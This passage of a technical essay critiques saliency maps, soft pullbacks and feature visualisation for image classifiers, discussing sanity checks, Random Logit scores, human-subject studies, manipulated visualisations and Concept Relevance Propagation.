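Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) shows that both it and DeconvNet partly reconstruct the image. DeconvNet is an older method that also discards negative signals but ignores the gates of the forward pass.

Their argument starts with a network that has one layer of random filters. Let y be a small patch of the image and w a filter whose weights have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The filter's gate is open if w·y is positive, so the open filters all point partly towards the patch. Their other components cancel on average, which gives

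E[gate × w] ≈ 0.4·y/‖y‖.

For each patch of the image, the backward pass adds up the filters that the patch activates, each multiplied by the signal that reaches it. With plain gradients, these signals are negative as often as positive, so the patch cancels out of the sum and leaves only noise. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the positive signals, so the sum is a positive multiple of the patch. Together, these sums reproduce the image, whichever class is being explained.

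DeconvNet needs max pooling to produce a readable picture. It ignores the ReLU gates, but pooling mostly selects positions where the gate is open. In a random network with 256 filters, Nie and colleagues got a readable picture from Guided Backpropagation and noise from DeconvNet and the plain gradient. When they added max pooling, DeconvNet's picture also became readable.

The reconstruction also depends on the filters being small, because many random filters can cover the possible directions of a small patch but not those of a whole image. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons gave a worse picture than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

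In a trained network, the reconstruction is only partial because the convolutional layers filter out patches without edges or other learned patterns, which explains why the maps look selective. But the filtering hardly depends on the class. Nie and colleagues compared maps for two random classes on 10,000 ImageNet images, and the maps from Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet differed much less than the gradient maps did. The researchers also slightly altered a panda photograph so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two stayed almost the same.

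*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a more favourable interpretation, that altered backward rules show which input information the network used in a decision rather than scoring each pixel. Even if so, such a map may not explain why the network chose "cat" over "dog". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still lists failed sanity checks as the typical fault of altered backward rules, with Guided Backpropagation as the example.

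### Are soft pullbacks exposed to the same failures?

A soft pullback also alters the backward pass. In an earlier version of their paper, Satkiewicz and colleagues say their ResNet50 maps look most like those of Guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods that failed. This resemblance is a reason to test soft pullbacks, but the known causes of failure do not apply to them directly.

Softening a gate changes how much of the signal passes, but it does not discard negative signals or negative weights. A soft pullback would therefore give noise at any temperature in the random network of Nie and colleagues, because the positive and negative signals still cancel. The theorem about matrices without negative entries doesn't apply, because the negative weights remain.

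PatternNet's backward pass converges even though it does not meet the conditions of that theorem. However, Sixt and colleagues found no sign in the plain weight matrices of VGG-16 that one direction increasingly dominates from layer to layer. This is mildly reassuring, because a soft pullback approaches the product of such matrices at high temperatures.

High temperatures make the map nearly the same for every photograph, and weight randomisation also cannot detect this problem. The map still depends on the weights and on the class, so it would pass the randomisation test while explaining nothing about the particular image. Detecting the problem would require comparing maps for the same class on different photographs.

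Some evidence suggests that soft pullbacks depend on the class. Their Focus score on mosaics is above chance for all three networks. Satkiewicz and colleagues also show a mosaic in which the pullback towards each of four visible classes highlights the correct region. But the mixed form of LRP shows that a map can highlight the correct region even when its details don't depend on the class.

### Random Logit

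Random Logit compares the maps for two classes on the same image. Satkiewicz and colleagues compute the Pearson correlation between the map for the correct class and the map for a random other class. Lower scores are supposed to be better. In the earlier version of the paper, they took their low scores as evidence that the maps are specific to the class.

The average score does not support this conclusion. The paper's formula takes the absolute value of each image's correlation, but the results table gives the absolute value of the average, so positive and negative correlations cancel. This is clear from the scores for soft pullbacks on ResNet50, which have an average of 0.062 and a standard deviation of 0.42. If the table used each image's absolute value, the scores would lie between 0 and 1, and with that average their standard deviation could be at most 0.24.

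The square root of mean² + standard deviation² estimates the typical size of a correlation, regardless of its sign. The paper does not include this calculation.

| Method | Mean, ResNet50 | Standard deviation, ResNet50 | Typical size, ResNet50 | Typical size, PVT | Typical size, VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Soft pullback | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
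| SmoothGrad | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| SmoothGrad with soft pullbacks | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| GradientAscent | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| PullbackAscent | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Soft pullbacks for two classes therefore tend to have more in common than gradients do, especially on ResNet50, where the map for one class accounts for about 18% of the variance in the map for the other, compared with 5% for gradients.

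An average correlation near zero would not rule out the failure that Sixt and colleagues describe, in which the backward pass converges. If it converged completely, the maps for any two classes would have the same pattern, possibly with opposite signs, so every correlation would be 1 or −1 and the average could still be zero. Soft pullbacks are far from that extreme, but raising the temperature moves them slightly towards it. On ResNet50, the standard deviation of the correlations rises from 0.26 at temperature 0.3 to 0.45 at temperature 1.

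Smoothness could account for part of this. Smooth maps have fewer independent values than speckled ones, so two unrelated smooth maps are more likely to have a large correlation by chance. Blurred gradients would again be a useful control. If their correlations were as large as those of soft pullbacks, we could conclude little from the results about how much either method depends on the class.

The low scores of GradientAscent are not necessarily a virtue, since two maps of unrelated noise would also have a correlation near zero.

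### Shared features in PullbackAscent

PullbackAscent's average correlation on ResNet50 is 0.21, compared with 0.002 for GradientAscent. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that PullbackAscent reuses features that classes share and gradually turns structures in the photograph into parts of the target class. If so, a higher correlation may reflect similarities between the classes rather than a lack of specificity.

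On ResNet50, the average correlation between the maps for two classes rises from 0.01 after one step of ascent to 0.21 after five and 0.22 after ten. But the typical size of the correlation, ignoring sign, falls from 0.43 to 0.28 and then 0.26. More steps thus make the maps less strongly related, while making the remaining correlations mostly positive. Small differences in the averages mean little, since a single step of PullbackAscent follows the same direction as a soft pullback, yet their average scores are 0.006 and 0.062.

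Shared features would explain why the correlations become positive, since an eye or a patch of fur can raise the scores of many animal classes. Linse and colleagues' ascent towards "poncho" produced animal faces, which also fits this explanation. But positive correlations could also come from a tendency to strengthen the same parts of the photograph whatever the target.

Comparing different pairs of classes would help distinguish these explanations. If shared features are responsible, the correlation should be high for two breeds of dog and low for a dog and a mosque. If the correlation is about the same for both pairs, the maps probably have a common component that does not depend on the class. One could also run PullbackAscent on the difference between two class scores, which cancels any feature that raises both equally.

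### The missing randomisation test

Satkiewicz and colleagues cite the work on sanity checks but do not report a weight-randomisation test of their own method. When Satkiewicz presented an early form of the method online, a reader warned that its striking pictures were weaker evidence than they seemed, because earlier saliency maps had misled people. Satkiewicz replied that a ReLU network approximates a more regular model during training, that this model is linear after a fixed transformation of the input, and that the pullbacks show its decision boundary. Satkiewicz added that five steps of ascent without regularisation gave sensible results specific to both the image and the class.

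The claim about a more regular model is a hypothesis, and the reader had already questioned whether sensible-looking pictures were good evidence. But the ascent pictures partly overcome this objection. PullbackAscent adds different features for each target class, and if the class is absent from the photograph, these features can come only from the learned weights. Guided Backpropagation, by contrast, gives almost the same map for every class. The argument is weaker for a single soft pullback towards the correct class, because the photograph already contains the object.

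In a randomisation test of soft pullbacks, random weights could make the pre-activations much smaller, and a temperature of 0.6 would then put nearly every gate close to 1/2. The map could then change because the softening became stronger rather than because the learned weights were gone. Adjusting the temperature to the typical size of each layer's pre-activations would avoid this.

The cosine test by Sixt and colleagues would be simpler because it leaves the trained network unchanged. It would send two random signals back from the last hidden layer, using the soft gates, and compute the cosine similarity between the resulting maps. A cosine near 1 or −1 for most pairs would mean that the last layer has almost no influence on the pattern in the map.

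## Do the pictures tell people what a neuron responds to?

A person can recognise what a picture shows and still be unable to say what the neuron does. The ostrich parts that PullbackAscent draws suggest that the network's weights contain patterns for ostriches. But a useful picture of a hidden neuron should also let people tell which photographs activate the neuron and which part of a photograph is responsible. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a measure of this called explanation utility, which is the proportion of correct predictions people make with an explanation minus the proportion they make without one.

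Satkiewicz and colleagues treat how their maps look as important evidence, though they acknowledge that how faithfulness scores relate to what people can interpret needs more study. The best-known experiments with people tested an older kind of picture, the feature visualisations of Olah and colleagues, which start from noise.

### Choosing the more activating photograph

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) studied channels in the hidden layers of InceptionV1. A channel is the set of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions, and its activation here is the average over all positions. Participants saw one photograph that activated the channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. As a guide, they also saw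 nine images that activate the channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These were either feature visualisations or real photographs.

The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with feature visualisations and 92% with photographs. Without reference images they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the explanation utility was roughly 30 percentage points for the visualisations and 40 for the photographs. People also answered faster and more confidently with photographs.

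In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures were 72% and 91%, or 64% and 73% when participants saw only one strongly activating image. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference, and neither did choosing channels whose visualisations looked especially clear. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of channels or the participants' inexperience.

Real photographs had an advantage, because the photographs in the question also came from the extremes of the channel's range. Borowski and colleagues reply, reasonably, that explanations are meant to show how a network responds to natural images. But supporters of feature visualisation make a more specific claim, that synthetic images isolate the cause of a channel's response, and this task does not test it. In photographs, a dog's eye nearly always comes with a dog's face, so examples cannot show which of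 the two activates the channel.

### Covering part of a photograph

If synthetic images isolate what causes a channel to activate, they should help people predict how covering part of a photograph changes its activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of each photograph that strongly activated a channel, and in each copy they covered a square of 90 × 90 pixels with the square's average colour. In one copy they covered the square that reduced the activation most, and in the other the square that reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

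Five groups of 50 crowd workers took the test. Those who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, and those who saw feature visualisations were right 67% of the time. The other three groups saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and feature visualisations, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, and they scored 66% to 67%. Someone who knew nothing about the channel could have scored 63% by always picking the copy that left the main object visible. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the crowd workers, so carelessness cannot explain the low scores.

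An explanation utility of seven points is small, and feature visualisations had no clear advantage over photographs. But the large squares may have hidden a real difference. A square that covers a dog's eye may also cover much of its face, so knowing that only the eye matters would not improve a person's score.

### Larger and newer networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether better networks have neurons that are easier to understand. They repeated the choice between two photographs for 767 units, mostly channels, in nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed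 every quality check.

With real photographs as references, people scored about 80% on all nine networks. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and people did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT. Feature visualisations were more helpful for an adversarially trained ResNet50 than for an ordinary one, which is consistent with robust networks having recognisable gradients. Real photographs still helped far more than feature visualisations, even for the adversarially trained network.

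The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks by asking about photographs near the 99th percentile of activation instead of the most extreme ones. These photographs still activate a unit more than almost all others do. Accuracy fell nearly to chance with feature visualisations, and it also fell sharply with real photographs. The unit's activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak for the extreme photographs, so the less extreme ones did not seem to form a different group. A person can therefore learn to recognise what activates a unit most strongly and still know little about how it usually behaves.

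These experiments are several years old and do not cover current vision models. They also did not include soft pullbacks or PullbackAscent, whose pictures might help people more or less than images generated from noise.

### Automated judges

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing people on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could build automated measures that agree with human results. They also tested whether how concentrated a unit's activation is within an image, or how rarely the unit is active, predicts how well people understand the unit. Neither did so reliably.

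Automated judging has become standard for language models, where the explanation is a sentence instead of a picture. In the usual procedure, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes it, a language model writes a description of a feature based on text that activates it, and the description is then scored on a prediction task. OpenAI introduced a version in 2023 in which GPT-4 simulates the feature's activations. EleutherAI, a research group, later cut the cost about 150-fold by using open models and a simpler task.

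*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines structural shortcuts in the data for evaluations in which a judge rates how well text fits a description. In one protocol it describes, the judge rates every word or word fragment from 0 to 9. The experiment with covered squares also had a shortcut, because the rule about the main object scored 63% without using any explanation. An automated test of pictures would therefore need a condition with no picture, as a test with human participants does.

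A vision model would also be a risky substitute for a person, because it might solve the task from faint patterns that people cannot see. A noisy gradient could then get a high score, which would show that the picture contains information about the neuron, but not that people can see that information.

### Networks altered to show the wrong picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, show that a feature visualisation can be clear and recognisable yet unrelated to how a neuron responds to photographs. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 so that a neuron responds to feathers in photographs, while its visualisation shows a doughnut.

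The circuit combines a feather neuron F, a doughnut neuron D and a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for images made by feature visualisation. One can write it as

B = ReLU(D − kE), C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C,

where k is a very large number. Here is an example with k = 100:

| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
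| Synthetic image of a doughnut | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

For a photograph, the large negative term turns off B, so A copies the feather neuron. During feature visualisation, the term turns off C instead, so gradient ascent on A follows the doughnut neuron. The trick works from the first step because the ascent starts from noise, which E easily distinguishes from a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues applied the trick to the entire last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

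Their second method needs no classifier. It adds units to a layer and gives them biases so negative that they stay inactive for every natural image. Feature visualisation drives activations far above their natural range, which activates these units, and they then determine the picture. In ResNet50, the researchers made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

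The first trick mostly fails against accentuation because the ascent begins with a photograph. E therefore starts at 1, B is firmly closed, and the backward signal goes to the feather neuron. This protection lasts only while E classifies the altered image as a photograph, and someone could train E to recognise accentuated images too.

Silent units are a greater concern. A plain gradient at the original photograph ignores them because their gates are closed, but ascent on the neuron's activation may eventually open those gates. Soft pullbacks could be affected even at the first step. If a photograph brings a silent unit's pre-activation up to −0.6, the soft gate still passes back 16% of the signal, although the unit never contributes to the neuron's activation on any natural image. The same kind of leak could occur in a network nobody has tampered with, since trained networks may also have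 units that are almost always off.

### Different paths through the network

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether unaltered networks have a similar problem by comparing how InceptionV1 processes photographs and feature visualisations of the same class. At each layer, they correlated the activations for pairs of images. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

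In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0. A synthetic cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. The mismatch is unsurprising in early layers, because a synthetic image can have unusual colours and textures, but it extended to layers that respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They recommend using the visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

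Accentuated photographs passed a version of this test, as described earlier, but starting from a photograph does not fully explain the result. When *Feature Accentuation* set the penalty for departing from the photograph to zero, the similarity dropped towards that of ordinary feature visualisations. PullbackAscent has no such penalty and relies on taking only a few steps. Applying the test to it would take little computation. One would run the image from each step through the network and check whether its hidden activations stay as close to those of real photographs as those of real photographs are to each other.

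### What the most activating image leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that some limits apply however good the visualisations look. Suppose someone knows which images activate a neuron most and least, and both activations. If they guess the midpoint of the two activations for every other image, their error is at most half the range. No way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, even if they know that the function from images to activations is a neural network or is piecewise linear. They also can't be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

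A small example shows why. Take images of two pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the neurons

f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂.

The functions f and g both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualisations are identical. But on the image (1, 0), f is 0.9 and g is 0.1.

These two neurons have different gradients, so the theorem does not carry over to a map traced back from a photograph. Such a map has a different weakness, which is that it describes the neuron only near one photograph. Another network could match the neuron there and behave differently everywhere else. The end point of a long ascent has both weaknesses, because it neither describes the neuron locally nor summarises its behaviour.

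The theorem is also about the worst case. People predicted activations better than chance in experiments by Borowski and colleagues, so trained networks are more predictable than the functions the proof allows, at least for extreme photographs.

### A test for hidden neurons

The soft-pullback benchmark covers only class scores, where we at least know from the class name what the neuron should detect. The experiments above suggest what a convincing test for a hidden neuron would include.

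In one part of the study, participants would see pullbacks or accentuated images for a randomly chosen neuron, then predict which of two new photographs activates it more. Some pairs should come from the middle of the neuron's range, because people did so badly at the 99th percentile. Separate groups should see no pictures, plain gradients, or photographs that strongly activate the neuron. The comparison with photographs matters most, because they are easy to collect and have been hard to outperform.

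Another part of the test is to change the image itself. If the map highlights a striped collar, one would remove the collar, or paste it into another photograph, and measure the neuron's pre-activation, which can change even while the neuron is off. Covering an equally large area elsewhere would show how much of the change comes from altering any part of the image. For accentuated images, one should also report whether the activation stays within the range that real photographs produce, since silent units and similar artefacts appear beyond it.

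### Concept Relevance Propagation

Some of this work exists for a related method. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, extend LRP so that one can follow the part of a class score that goes through a chosen hidden channel. LRP's basic rule is

Rᵢ = (zᵢ / Σz) · R,

where R is the neuron's relevance (its share of the score), Rᵢ is the input's relevance, and zᵢ is the input's value times its weight. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) does the same but sets the relevance of all other channels in the chosen layer to zero.

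For example, suppose a fur channel contributes 6 and an eye channel contributes 2 to a "dog" score of 8. The fur channel gets 4 from the first pixel and 2 from the second, and the eye channel gets 0.5 and 1.5. The LRP map adds these contributions to give (4.5, 3.5), while CRP separates them into (4, 2) for fur and (0.5, 1.5) for the eye. One could mask the signal in a soft pullback in the same way.

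CRP shows how a channel contributes to a class, while a backward pass that starts at the channel itself shows what raises its activation. To show what the channel stands for, Achtibat and colleagues add real photographs, chosen because the channel has high relevance for a prediction rather than high activation.

The difference between activation and relevance can be large. In a version of VGG-16, four channels all responded to buttons and keys. For a photograph of a laptop, a channel for keyboard layouts counted in favour of "laptop", while two channels for round buttons counted against it. For a remote control, the roles were almost reversed. Someone could therefore predict these activations perfectly and still not know how the network uses them.

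Achtibat and colleagues also switched off, one after another, the 20 channels most relevant to the watermarked region of a photograph of a safe. The channels helped the classification but were not decisive for it. This tests whether the class depends on the channels, but testing whether the channels depend on the watermark would require removing the watermark from the photograph.

In their study with people, the participants had to decide whether a black border around an image had influenced a classifier. The researchers had trained one network to use the border and another not to. Each group of 25 people saw one type of explanation. Three of the five groups did as follows:

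| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example photographs | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

The group shown Integrated Gradients maps did no better than chance but reported the highest confidence, about 77%. People also rated the maps from Integrated Gradients and LRP as the clearest and those from CRP as the least clear. Feeling that you understand a picture is therefore poor evidence that the picture is informative.

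The study supports CRP for finding a known flaw, but the participants knew what to look for, and they did not predict any neuron's activation. The study also doesn't show how much the backward pass contributed, because only the CRP group saw example photographs. A group that saw example photographs chosen by activation would have separated the effect of the backward pass from that of the photographs. Sixt and colleagues also found that many LRP rules lose information about where the signal started. If that happens below the chosen layer, the maps for two channels could differ in location but have much the same fine detail.

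### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. It is unclear whether this is true of channel 361, one of the channels that reacted to the watermark. Achtibat and colleagues found that the network uses it to recognise watermarks in photographs of safes, whistles and can openers, and also for a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. All of these contain thin white strokes, so the channel may have one simple meaning with several uses. Either way, removing it to stop the network from relying on watermarks could harm the recognition of pumas.

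Choosing example photographs separately for each class shows these uses. A map for one photograph cannot, although it can show which use applies there. Suppose a neuron adds up the outputs of a cat detector and a car detector, and a photograph of a cat gives them pre-activations of 3 and −0.6. The gradient goes only through the cat detector. A soft pullback also sends some of the signal through the car detector, and repeated steps could turn that signal into visible wheels. The picture would correctly show that the neuron also responds to cars, but it would misrepresent why the neuron responded to this photograph.

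A single neuron is sometimes the wrong thing to explain. The human experiments tested one unit at a time, and Zimmermann and colleagues note that this assumes the network stores each feature in its own unit. A backward pass can start just as easily from a combination of neurons, by sending back one weight for each neuron instead of a single 1. *Feature Accentuation* defines features in this general way.

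Finding combinations with only one meaning is harder. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders largely for this purpose. These split a layer's activations into many rarely active features, but *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports hidden polysemanticity in those features too. A test that uses only the strongest examples can easily miss it. If the top hundred images for a feature all show cats but the next thousand include cars, the description "cats" will pass the test.
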